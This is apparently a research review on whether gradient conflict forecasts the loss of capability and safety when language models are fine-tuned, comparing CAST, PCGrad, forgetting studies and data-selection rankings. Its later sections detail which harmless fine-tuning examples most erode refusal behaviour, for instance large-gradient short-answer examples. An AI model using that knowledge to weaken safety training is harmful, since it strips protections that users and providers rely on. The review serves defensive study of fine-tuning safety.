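Gradients conflict much more strongly in some individual heads than in the whole model. In Llama, the most conflicting quarter of heads has an average cosine of about −0.26 and the least conflicting quarter +0.34, while the average over all heads is close to zero. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning on mathematics and question answering. The full-model cosine stayed near zero throughout training and did not explain a later drop in mathematics performance, but gradients in individual modules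 consistently conflicted or agreed.

### Fewer heads or better-chosen heads

The CAST experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-v0.2. The researchers sorted each model's attention heads into four equal groups by score and trained one group at a time with LoRA. They changed only the query matrices, which help determine the earlier words a head draws on. Every run used the same 10,000 examples, half of them harmless requests, and the main results are averages over three random seeds.

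In the table, capability is the average score on two multiple-choice tests and two mathematics tests. Safety is the share of harmful prompts that the model resisted, averaged over three tests.

| Heads trained | Llama capability | Llama safety | Qwen capability | Qwen safety | Mistral capability | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
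| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from training fewer heads. Training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them preserved 21.0 more points of capability in Llama, 20.6 in Qwen and 4.8 in Mistral. Choosing the lowest-scoring quarter instead of a random one added another 3.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points, respectively.

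The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters is larger, at 5.3, 18.5 and 13.3 points. In Qwen, though, capability did not rise steadily as the score fell. From highest-scoring to lowest-scoring, the four quarters ended at 54.8, 53.0, 53.9 and 73.3. Almost all of the difference came from the mathematics tests. On school mathematics, the lowest-scoring quarter reached 83.8 per cent and the others between 30 and 36, while MMLU scores hardly changed. In the paper's examples, damaged models give a number without any working or refuse a harmless question. Much of the measured loss in capability may therefore come from models no longer working through problems step by step.

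In Mistral, training the lowest-scoring quarter of heads raised safety by 15 points, compared with 20 for the highest-scoring quarter and 23 for all heads, so some of the preserved capability may reflect less safety learning. In Llama, every option raised safety to above 90 per cent.

Another experiment on Llama suggests that no score for individual heads could fully predict the loss of capability, because the harm from training a head depends on which other heads are trained with it. Training the three highest-scoring quarters of the heads together left capability at 57.8. Adding the lowest-scoring quarter, which CAST rates as safest to train, lowered it to 36.8.

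### What changes under PCGrad

The researchers repeated these runs with PCGrad, which removed the part of the safety gradient that conflicted with a gradient computed on the same exam questions. The table shows capability with PCGrad, with the change from ordinary training in brackets.

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.7 (+22.9) | 74.1 (+24.2) | 38.6 (+12.5) |
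| Random quarter | 60.2 (+2.4) | 57.7 (−12.8) | 35.8 (+4.9) |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 62.0 (+6.0) | 55.7 (+0.8) | 34.9 (+15.6) |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 64.8 (+3.5) | 74.2 (+0.9) | 36.5 (+4.0) |

When all heads were trained, PCGrad recovered most of the lost capability. Compared with ordinary training, safety was less than a point lower in Llama, but 12 points lower in Qwen and 14 points lower in Mistral. The researchers did not compare PCGrad with a weighted sum of the safety and exam losses, so the recovery may not have come from removing conflict.

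If conflict caused the damage in the highest-scoring heads, PCGrad should help those heads most and close the gap between the groups. Mistral fits this prediction well, with the gap shrinking from 13.3 points to 1.6. The gap roughly halved in Llama but stayed at 18.5 points in Qwen, where PCGrad also made the random quarter much worse. The CAST team takes the remaining gap as a sign that the score captures something projection cannot correct. If so, that something is probably not gradient conflict, at least in Qwen.

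### Testing the forecast

To test whether the score predicts lost capability, the researchers divided each group's loss of capability by its gain in safety. They then correlated this ratio with the group's average conflict score, separately for each model. They did the same with a ratio that counts only the loss on MMLU, and repeated both tests with each half of the score alone.

Each correlation is computed from only four groups. With four points and normally distributed data, unrelated quantities are equally likely to produce any correlation from −1 to 1. The two-sided p-value, the chance of a correlation at least this strong in either direction if the quantities are unrelated, is therefore 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation. The table gives this p-value in brackets.

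| Predictor | Capability lost | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | All four tests | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.73 (0.27) | 0.95 (0.05) |
| Combined score | MMLU only | 0.99 (0.01) | 1.00 (<0.01) | 0.94 (0.06) |
| Gradient conflict alone | All four tests | 0.96 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.38) | 0.77 (0.23) |
| Gradient conflict alone | MMLU only | −0.13 (0.87) | 0.52 (0.48) | 0.67 (0.33) |
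| Sensitivity alone | All four tests | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.46 (0.54) | 0.73 (0.27) |
| Sensitivity alone | MMLU only | 0.96 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.90) | 0.85 (0.15) |

The published paper's introduction reports correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between the combined score and the overall cost ratio, but its results section reports correlations of 0.80 or above. The introduction's range is correct, because the group scores in the appendix give correlations of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.95. Even a correlation of 0.80 would have a p-value of 0.20.

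The three models together are stronger evidence than any one of them. In all three, the combined score put the four groups in the right order for the MMLU ratio. Random orderings would do that once in 13,824 attempts, though this comparison is fair only if the researchers chose the formula before seeing these results. The score also uses questions from MMLU, which makes the MMLU ratio the easiest result to forecast.

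Gradient conflict alone was much less reliable. It had no useful relationship with the MMLU ratio in Llama, and none of its other correlations in Qwen or Mistral came close to significance. But in all three models, the quarter of heads with the least gradient conflict had the lowest overall cost ratio, which would happen by chance once in 64 attempts. Training that quarter left capability at 60.5, 73.8 and 33.1, about as high as with the combined score. The safety and capability gradients agree in these heads, with average cosines between 0.18 and 0.34. Agreement between gradients therefore seems to identify heads that are safe to train, but the degree of conflict among the remaining heads does little to predict how much damage training them will do.

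Some of the Mistral results need checking. The seven scores after training the lowest-scoring quarter reappear, to within 0.01, in the row for the least sensitive quarter. Six of them also appear unchanged in a separate DPO experiment. Different training runs would almost never agree to two decimal places, so a copying error is likely.

### When the calibration questions change

The forecast also depends on the questions used to calculate the capability gradient and the sensitivity ranks. The researchers recalculated the scores for Llama and Qwen with only 100 MMLU questions, and again with 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The next table gives the rank correlation between the predicted order of the groups and their overall cost ratios, calculated from the published scores. A value of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and −1 means it is exactly reversed.

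| Calibration questions | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from MMLU | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 from MMLU | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 100 from GSM8K | −0.4 | −0.6 |

When the score used 100 MMLU questions, Qwen's highest-scoring group kept 73.9 points of capability, compared with 54.8 when it used 500. When the score used mathematics problems, Llama's lowest-scoring group lost the most capability of the four. The researchers attribute this to the sensitivity term, which may underestimate heads that matter for mathematics because switching off one head rarely breaks a long chain of reasoning. These extra results look like single runs, so they are stronger evidence that the forecast is fragile than that it predicts the wrong direction.

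Results were more favourable when the researchers trained key and value matrices instead of query matrices. The low-scoring group again kept more capability than the high-scoring group in all three models, although training everything was better still in Mistral. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the low-scoring group ended at 71.7 and the high-scoring group at 68.6.

Even a reliable CAST score would not predict the size of the alignment tax. It ranks heads within one model, and the average scores of the four groups are nearly the same in Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Yet the highest-scoring group lost 0.41 points of capability per point of safety in Llama and 1.10 in Qwen. CAST also doesn't compare safety datasets or predict which abilities will decline.

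Those differences can be large. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model with DPO using eight random seeds and found average losses of 0.6 points on an extraction task, 3.5 on producing structured data and 30.2 on a routing task. Extraction lost little even though the preference data did not directly cover it, so missing coverage alone could not predict the losses. Young's proposal to predict each task's loss from its angle to safety remains untested.

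### Forecasting what a model will forget

Studies of forgetting offer larger tests, because researchers can fine-tune a model on many tasks and check thousands of old examples after each one. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, separately on 85 tasks. They measured how much each task raised the loss on documents from the model's pretraining data, then compared the increase with several measures of similarity between task and document.

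The inner product of the task and document gradients had a correlation of 0.06 with forgetting, which accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation. Jin and Ren also tried the inner product of the document's gradient with the weight change that fine-tuning produced. By the first-order rule, this should equal the rise in loss, but its correlation with forgetting was −0.003. The forecast would therefore have failed even if the weight change had been known in advance.

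A much simpler description worked better. Jin and Ren gave each task one number for how much forgetting it causes and each document one number for how easily the model forgets it. The product of the two explained more than half of the variation in forgetting. Much of the forgetting did not depend on the relationship between a particular task and a particular document, which is what gradient conflict describes.

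They used this regularity to predict forgetting on a new task from 30 measured examples and the record of earlier tasks. Their best method reached an F1 score (a measure of prediction accuracy from 0 to 100) of 58, compared with 6 for random guessing. The method works only after at least a few steps of fine-tuning, so it replaces compute-intensive testing but cannot forecast forgetting before training.

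Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, report a much stronger link. They trained five Qwen and Llama models on questions from four benchmarks that the models had answered wrongly, then checked which of the models' previously correct answers became wrong. Among the questions first answered correctly, they took those whose gradients had a negative inner product with the gradients of the training questions, and compared the most negative third with the least negative third. The models lost more answers in the most negative third in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The median loss was 38 per cent in that third and less than 1 per cent in the least negative third.

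Part of this link may come from the size of the gradients. Yang and colleagues used inner products without dividing by the gradients' lengths, and a question that a model only just answers correctly has a long gradient. For a single choice, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores has a length roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. It is about fifty times as long at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Narrowly correct answers are also the easiest to lose, so a ranking by inner product could predict which answers are lost without measuring conflict. Comparing questions with equal p would separate the effect of gradient size from that of conflict.

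Yang and colleagues also froze every parameter that contributed negatively to the inner product, and forgetting almost disappeared. This is evidence that conflict causes forgetting, although their method could use the old questions on which they measured forgetting. Their old and new questions also came from the same benchmarks and had the same format, whereas Jin and Ren compared instruction tasks with ordinary documents. Safety prompts and mathematics problems are about as different from each other as instruction tasks are from ordinary documents.

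### Accurate for one step, wrong for a whole run

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, investigated why first-order forecasts fail. For each fact a model knew, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The model forgets the fact when the margin falls below zero.

They moved the parameters slightly in several directions chosen from the gradients, repeated the same fine-tuning run after each move, and recorded how each margin changed. They then used these measurements to predict the effect of new small moves. Across six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured changes ranged from 0.974 to 0.998.

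Su and Zhang used this first-order model to make five predictions about forgetting, which they registered in advance, but all five failed. They predicted, for example, that changing the direction of added noise would alter the forgetting rate by 14.5 percentage points, but the measured change was 3.2. The predictions failed because the parameters moved too far for the first-order model to be accurate. In the smallest language model, forgetting a single fact took a parameter change about 18 times as large as any on which Su and Zhang had checked it. Random variation between batches was enough by itself to move the parameters about ten times too far in a 40-step run.

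OGPSA, Sun and colleagues' projection method, limits this problem by regularly refreshing its gradients, but a forecast made at the start has to hold for the whole run.

Su and Zhang could still identify facts that were safe from being forgotten. They compared each fact's smallest margin in a trial run with an estimate of how much its sensitivity to parameter changes shifted during that run. In the 1,436 cases where the margin was larger than the shift, the model never forgot the fact. When the shift was at least 16 times the margin, the model forgot 63 per cent of facts in at least one run. These results fit the theory that curvature determines when first-order predictions fail.

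The measurements took about as much computation as 38 fine-tuning runs, yet the trial-run margin alone ranked facts by risk more accurately than the simplified version of the bound in five of six comparisons. The experiments used plain gradient steps. With Adam, the effects of the small moves stopped being proportional to their size after about ten steps.

### Simpler predictors

The size of the update is another possible predictor of forgetting, because a model whose weights barely change can forget little. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared several predictors in a small image network by fitting a curve for each. The L1 size of the weight change (the sum of the absolute changes) explained 34 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and weighting the change by Fisher information raised this to 58 per cent. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original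 and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task, which explained 96 per cent.

In language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship in its own language-model experiments, with a correlation of 0.52, which accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation. Both KL divergence and update size can be measured only once training has begun, so a developer can use them to decide whether to stop a run but not to choose a dataset beforehand.

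The size of an update only partly predicts forgetting, because the curvature of the loss along the update matters too. In one experiment in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), real updates aligned so closely with high-curvature directions that they caused about a thousand times as much forgetting as random updates. If a model has already learned the old task well, the cosine similarity between the old and new tasks' gradients at the start of training would predict little of this damage.

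Overlap can be measured before training, but how well it predicts forgetting varies. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) measured how strongly old and new tasks were coupled in small image networks. The rank correlation between coupling strength and later forgetting was 0.88 on handwritten digits and 0.36 on photographs. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* reports a correlation of 0.994 between its angle formula and forgetting on artificial tasks constructed with chosen angles. The correlation reversed to −0.507 across pairs of real image tasks, which the paper attributes to differences in task difficulty.

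*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 400 language-model components most important to each task. Fine-tuning on one task lowered performance on a second task more when the two tasks shared more of these components, and protecting the shared components recovered part of the loss. Like CAST's sensitivity term, this measure of overlap depends on what the components do and does not require the gradients to conflict.

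None of these comparisons tests the cosine between safety and capability gradients against simpler predictors of the alignment tax. Researchers could do so by computing the cosine for many safety datasets and several models, training on each dataset, and checking whether the cosine predicts capability loss in models left out of the analysis. A short trial run on each dataset would be the natural baseline, since it measures early capability loss directly and needs no theory of its cause.

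## Does gradient conflict forecast the loss of safety?

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model would like to know in advance which datasets will make the model less safe. Screening for harmful text misses some of them, because ordinary instruction data can also weaken refusals. Gradient conflict could in principle catch the rest. The company would compute the gradient on a customer's data, take its inner product with a safety gradient, and reject the data if the result was strongly negative. But on harmless data, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02, which predicts no damage. Researchers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether gradients can identify which examples in a harmless dataset do the most damage.

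### Harmless examples that do more damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, filtered openly harmful entries out of two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They ranked the remaining examples by comparing the direction of each example's gradient in Llama-2-7B-Chat with the gradients of harmful answers. A second ranking also used the gradients of safe answers to the same requests. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over five runs.

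| Dataset | Reference gradients | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful answers only | 46.6 | 13.0 | 53.1 |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe answers | 66.5 | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| Dolly | Harmful answers only | 4.9 | 8.2 | 47.9 |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe answers | 53.3 | 8.2 | 17.5 |

When harmful answers were the only reference, the ranking did not predict which examples would damage safety. The lowest-ranked examples, which were supposed to be the safest, did more damage than the highest-ranked ones in both datasets. Adding safe answers to the reference let the ranking identify both dangerous and unusually safe examples in Alpaca. In Dolly, it identified the dangerous examples, but the lowest-ranked examples still did more damage than random ones. That difference may be due to chance, because the results varied so much between runs.

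Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found similar damage when they ranked examples by the size of each one's own gradient, adjusted for answer length. An AI judge scored the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 3.5 after training on 100 highly ranked examples from Alpaca and 3.7 after training on 100 from Dolly, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 after training on random examples. This ranking uses no safety data, so it cannot measure conflict with a safety objective. Examples ranked with the gradients of a single small model also damaged models from other families and larger models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the danger cannot depend much on one model's parameters.

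### Removing the high-conflict examples

Both studies show that some harmless examples damage safety more than others. If gradient conflict causes this difference, training on a dataset without the conflicting examples should leave safety mostly intact. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026).

They used three versions of the model: the original, one with further training on 256 safety examples, and one with further training on about 10,000 refusals. They fine-tuned each version on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or from the low-conflict end of one of two rankings. The first ranking compared each example's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers, and the second used Guan and colleagues' method. The table shows harmful-response rates in per cent.

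| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | Random examples | Low-conflict, first ranking | Low-conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| + 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| + 10,000 refusals | 0.0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Every low-conflict set destroyed most of the model's safety. Guo and colleagues concluded that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but is not necessary for it. Choosing low-conflict examples by the first ranking avoided about a third of the damage in the first two models and a seventh in the last. Results were mixed under the second ranking, and the low-conflict examples did more harm than random ones in the model with 10,000 refusals.

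The experiments used only two random seeds. Elsewhere, the paper reports rates of 75.4, 85.7 and 59.6 per cent for what appears to be the same random-example experiment, so differences of up to about 4 points are probably noise. The reductions of 20 points or more are too large to be noise. Guo and colleagues also selected high-conflict examples and write that these broke safety to a comparable degree, but the results table includes only the low-conflict and random sets. Without the high-conflict figures, readers cannot tell how well either ranking orders examples by the damage they do.

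### What the two rankings measure

More seriously, neither ranking measures gradient conflict with safety. The first measures similarity to gradients from harmful answers, not opposition to a safety loss. The second depends on gradient size and answer length.

A two-parameter model shows the difference. Suppose the loss gradient is (2, 1) for harmful answers and (2, −1) for refusals. The first parameter controls a feature shared by harmful answers and refusals, such as replying in full sentences, and the second controls whether the model complies. Suppose also that a harmless example, perhaps a question with a one-word answer, has gradient (−2, 1). Its inner product with the harmful gradient is −4 + 1 = −3, so it counts as very safe under the first ranking. Its inner product with the refusal gradient is −4 − 1 = −5. A training step with a learning rate of 0.1 on this example would therefore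 raise the loss on harmful answers by 0.3, but it would raise the loss on refusals by 0.5.

This could explain why the lowest-ranked examples in He and colleagues' experiments were so dangerous until the ranking also accounted for safe answers. Guo and colleagues used the version of the ranking without safe answers, which had already failed to sort examples properly. Their experiment shows that avoiding similarity to harmful gradients does not protect a model, but it does not show whether examples whose gradients agree with refusals would have been safe.

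He and colleagues' ranking improved on Alpaca when they added safe answers, which is some evidence that gradient conflict forecasts the loss of safety. But they did not test a ranking that used safe answers alone, so how much conflict contributes by itself is unknown.

### Training harsh enough to break anything

Guo and colleagues' training settings also made it hard for the rankings to succeed. They updated all of the model's parameters for five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20, or 25 steps. When He and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes on the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, random Alpaca examples produced a harmful-response rate of only 13.0 per cent. The two teams used different test prompts and judges, but those differences probably don't explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points. If random examples nearly always make a model unsafe, a ranking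 of examples has few safe outcomes to predict.

Fine-tuning also damaged Llama-3.1's general ability. After 100 examples, the original model's score on MMLU's exam questions fell from 68.6 to 55.0. Guessing would score about 25, so the model lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety. That description fits their Qwen2.5-7B results better, where 100 examples raised the harmful-response rate from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent while the MMLU score fell by less than 5 points.

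The outcome was very different with LoRA. The following results are for the original Llama model and Alpaca data.

| Training method | Examples | Harmful-response rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| LoRA | 100 | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5,000 | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| LoRA | 5,000 | 44.8 | 65.3 |

With 100 examples, changing the training method made a difference of 73 points, far more than choosing low-conflict examples did. But LoRA's protection weakened with more data and depended on the starting model. Extra safety training had brought two versions of the model to zero harmful responses before fine-tuning, but it left both more fragile than the original under LoRA. After LoRA training on 100 examples, the harmful response rate was 24.5 per cent for the version with 256 extra safety examples and 11.0 per cent for the version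 with 10,000 refusals.

Settings can matter greatly even within full fine-tuning. Kim, Kwak and colleagues chose them more carefully for Llama-2-7B-Chat and reduced the rate of responses without a refusal from 16.0 to 4.6 per cent when fine-tuning on Dolly, and from 18.5 to 8.1 per cent on Alpaca. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10 with Dolly but fell from 4.98 to 4.67 with Alpaca. Using a running average of the model's weights lowered the rates further, to 2.7 per cent with Dolly and 3.1 per cent with Alpaca, without any safety data.

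Across their runs, models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to give more harmful responses, so during training the size of the update is a warning sign of lost safety as well as forgetting.

### Damage from random changes

Kim, Kwak and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of an aligned model. As the noise grew, the model lost its refusals before it lost much of its ability to follow instructions. At a standard deviation of 0.004, safety had disappeared while the instruction-following score was still declining slowly.

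The random noise in this experiment has billions of dimensions, so it is almost orthogonal to any safety gradient. By the first-order rule, it should barely change the safety loss. The damage must therefore come mainly from curvature, so a model can lose its safety without gradient conflict at the start.

But random movement alone probably does not explain the loss of safety in Guo and colleagues' models. If they used Adam, 25 steps at their learning rate of 0.00005 would move each parameter by at most about 0.00125, less than a third of the noise level at which safety disappeared. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that fine-tuning on ordinary examples moves a model in directions that are worse for safety than random ones. Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to "generic benign fine-tuning drift", and this drift seems to have a consistent direction, possibly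 because nearly all instruction data train the model to comply with requests, whatever the subject.

Another result from Kim, Kwak and colleagues suggests that training on harmless data does conflict with safety once it is under way. They tried A-GEM, a simplified form of gradient episodic memory that projects the task gradient only when it conflicts with the average gradient on stored safety examples. A-GEM reduced the rate from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent on Dolly and from 18.5 to 2.3 per cent on Alpaca, which it could not have done if there had been no conflicts. Mixing the safety examples into the training data reduced it only to 4.8 and 9.8 per cent.

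Some of A-GEM's advantage may be due to slower learning or excess caution. MT-Bench scores fell from 4.46 to 3.81 on Dolly, and the score on harmless but complicated prompts fell from 80 to 68. Still, the result is consistent with the fourth-power theory. In that theory, conflict appears only after training begins, so a forecast based on the initial gradients would miss it.

### An explanation based on the last layers

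Guo and colleagues propose that a model fine-tuned on harmless data still recognizes harmful requests, but that the fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognition and refusal. They place the disruption in the last layers and offer three kinds of evidence.

The first is curvature. They estimated the Fisher information for refusals from 100 harmful prompts, separately for each weight matrix, and recorded its largest eigenvalue. This value measures how sensitive refusals are to a weight change in the direction that affects them most. Safety training had reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it continued to fall in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer. The corresponding value for science questions rose 1.2-fold.

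These measurements may partly reflect how likely the refusals are. The estimate uses gradients of the log-probability of refusal text, and those gradients shrink as refusals become more certain. Successful safety training would therefore lower the measured curvature, and losing refusals would raise it again. An 11.2-fold rise requires gradients only about 3.3 times as long, because the eigenvalue depends on the square of their length. The curvature could therefore be a symptom of lost safety rather than its cause, although this doesn't explain why the rise was limited to the last layers.

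The second kind of evidence comes from the model's internal activations. Guo and colleagues decoded each layer's activations as if they were the final output. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying started to grow earlier and became stronger. They then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusal words over compliance words.

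That percentage is less informative than it sounds. Only one normalization and one matrix multiplication separate the final layer's activation from the probabilities of the first word, so copying that activation copies nearly the whole decision, whichever layers produced it. The decoded signals support the theory better, because they show that some preference for refusal survives in earlier layers.

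The third kind of evidence is how quickly safety returns. Ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased the model's knowledge of what is harmful. The fast recovery is still consistent with gradient conflict, because if training on harmless data raises the loss on refusals, a few steps on refusals can lower it again, whether the damage was in the last layer or spread across the network. Some of the recovered models may also have started refusing harmless requests, which none of the benchmarks measures.

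A better test of the curvature theory uses adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), an optimizer that steers training toward parameters where small changes affect the loss less. With 100 examples, ASAM lowered the harmful-response rate from 63.6 to 32.7 per cent in the original Qwen model, and from 75.4 to 63.3 per cent in Llama. This suggests that curvature contributes to the collapse, at least in Qwen. But developers can't yet use the theory to forecast the collapse, because they can measure the rise in curvature only after fine-tuning.

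### Similarity between safety data and later data

Comparing the original safety data with the data for a later task could forecast the loss of safety without any fine-tuning. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety erodes more when the two are similar. They measured similarity between the model's internal representations of the examples, not between gradients.

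To control the safety data, they built their own aligned models from the base versions of Llama-2. They trained each model on general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. These examples were either the most similar to the later task, the least similar, or chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on dialogue summaries. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful after this fine-tuning.

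| Model and later task | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, summaries | 1,000 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 7B, summaries | 5,000 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, summaries | 1,000 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
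| 13B, summaries | 5,000 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

The least similar safety data gave the lowest rate in all eight comparisons, which would be unlikely if similarity had no effect. But the effect is small. In the 7B model, the results for the most and least similar data differ by 3 to 7 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, and with that many prompts a difference of 4 points could easily be sampling error. The gaps in the 13B model are larger, at 4 to 10 points, but part of them existed before the later fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, the models trained on the most similar data started with an average rate of 16.7 per cent, compared with 10.3 per cent for those trained on the least similar.

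In three of the eight comparisons, random safety data did worse than the most similar data, so the rate did not rise steadily with similarity. The later task and the amount of safety data often mattered more than similarity. In the 7B model fine-tuned on summaries, for instance, using 5,000 random safety examples instead of 1,000 lowered the rate by 12 points.

The experiment's setup also differs slightly from a fine-tuning provider's situation. Hsiung and colleagues kept the later task fixed and changed the safety data, whereas a provider has one aligned model and must judge many possible datasets. They propose that providers keep several aligned models and choose the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's data. A later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* cautions that the measured similarity could change with another layer or another way of prompting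 the model.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues did compare different fine-tuning datasets, and their results point the other way. They used a different similarity measure and a public set of safety examples. Of their three ordinary datasets, ORCA was the most similar to the safety data, scoring 0.013, compared with 0.005 for Alpaca and 0.002 for Dolly, and it also did the least damage. The model gave no harmful responses after training on 15,000 ORCA examples, and the rate was 0.2 per cent after 50,000. All three scores are very low, and the researchers doubt that similarity alone can explain the difference in damage.

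Both results could be right, because similarity between two datasets does not show whether they change a model in the same direction. A similar dataset might reinforce safety training if its answers are careful and well explained, but undo it if it rewards immediate compliance.

### Gradient size

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested a simpler forecast based only on the length of each example's gradient. They computed the gradients of Dolly's 15,000 examples in the aligned model before fine-tuning. They then trained separate models on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, the 3,000 closest to the median length, and a random 3,000. The harmful-response rates, in per cent, were as follows.

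| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Medium gradients | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The order is the same in both models. Choosing examples with medium gradients halved the rate compared with random selection. The random set was the same size, so the improvement did not come from training on less data.

In further experiments, the team trained models on four tasks in sequence and used the model's current gradients to select examples from each batch. This method filters data during training and doesn't forecast the loss of safety, but the pattern was similar. For Qwen2.5, the average rate was 36.7 per cent with all the data, 31.1 with a random fifth and 10.2 with medium-gradient examples. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, with rates of 3.0 to 13.3 per cent across three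 models, compared with 6.0 to 18.3 for medium gradients, but it lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The rates varied widely between stages of training, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Two observations suggest that large gradients mark a dangerous kind of example rather than doing harm by causing large training steps. First, Bach and colleagues used AdamW, which adjusts for the overall size of the gradients, so a model trained only on large-gradient examples should not take much longer steps than the others. Second, clipping, which limits the length of each gradient, lowered Qwen2.5's rate only from 36.7 to 31.2 per cent. They take this as proof that the problem lies in particular examples rather than in gradient size itself, but the clipping test is weaker than it looks because AdamW would also cancel much of clipping's effect.

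The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks. Their answers averaged 11.5 word fragments, compared with 54.6 for examples with medium gradients and 201.7 for those with small ones. The aligned models tend to write long answers, so very short target answers produce a high loss. Short answers also make gradients noisier, because an example's gradient is an average over the word fragments in its answer. If the noise were independent across fragments, answers of 11.5 fragments would have gradients about 2.2 times as large as answers of 54.6. The actual ratio was 4.3, so answer length could account for a good part of the difference in gradient size.

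A developer might therefore get a similar forecast just by counting words, though Bach and colleagues did not test this. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that gradient size adds some information beyond answer length, because their ranking still found damaging examples after they adjusted for it.

Gradient direction contributed little to these results. Even in selected parts of the final layer, the size of an example's gradient correlated at only 0.18 to 0.41 with how closely the gradient pointed back towards the pretrained model. Bach and colleagues did not test whether direction predicts the loss of safety among examples with gradients of similar size.

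### Which forecast has the best evidence

Gradient size is currently the best-supported predictor for a developer choosing among harmless examples before training. It correctly ranked the large-gradient, random and medium-gradient sets by loss of safety in two model families, at a learning rate at which some runs could stay safe. It also requires no safety data. Its main weakness is that the forecast made before training has been tested on only one dataset, and nobody has compared it with a forecast based on answer length.

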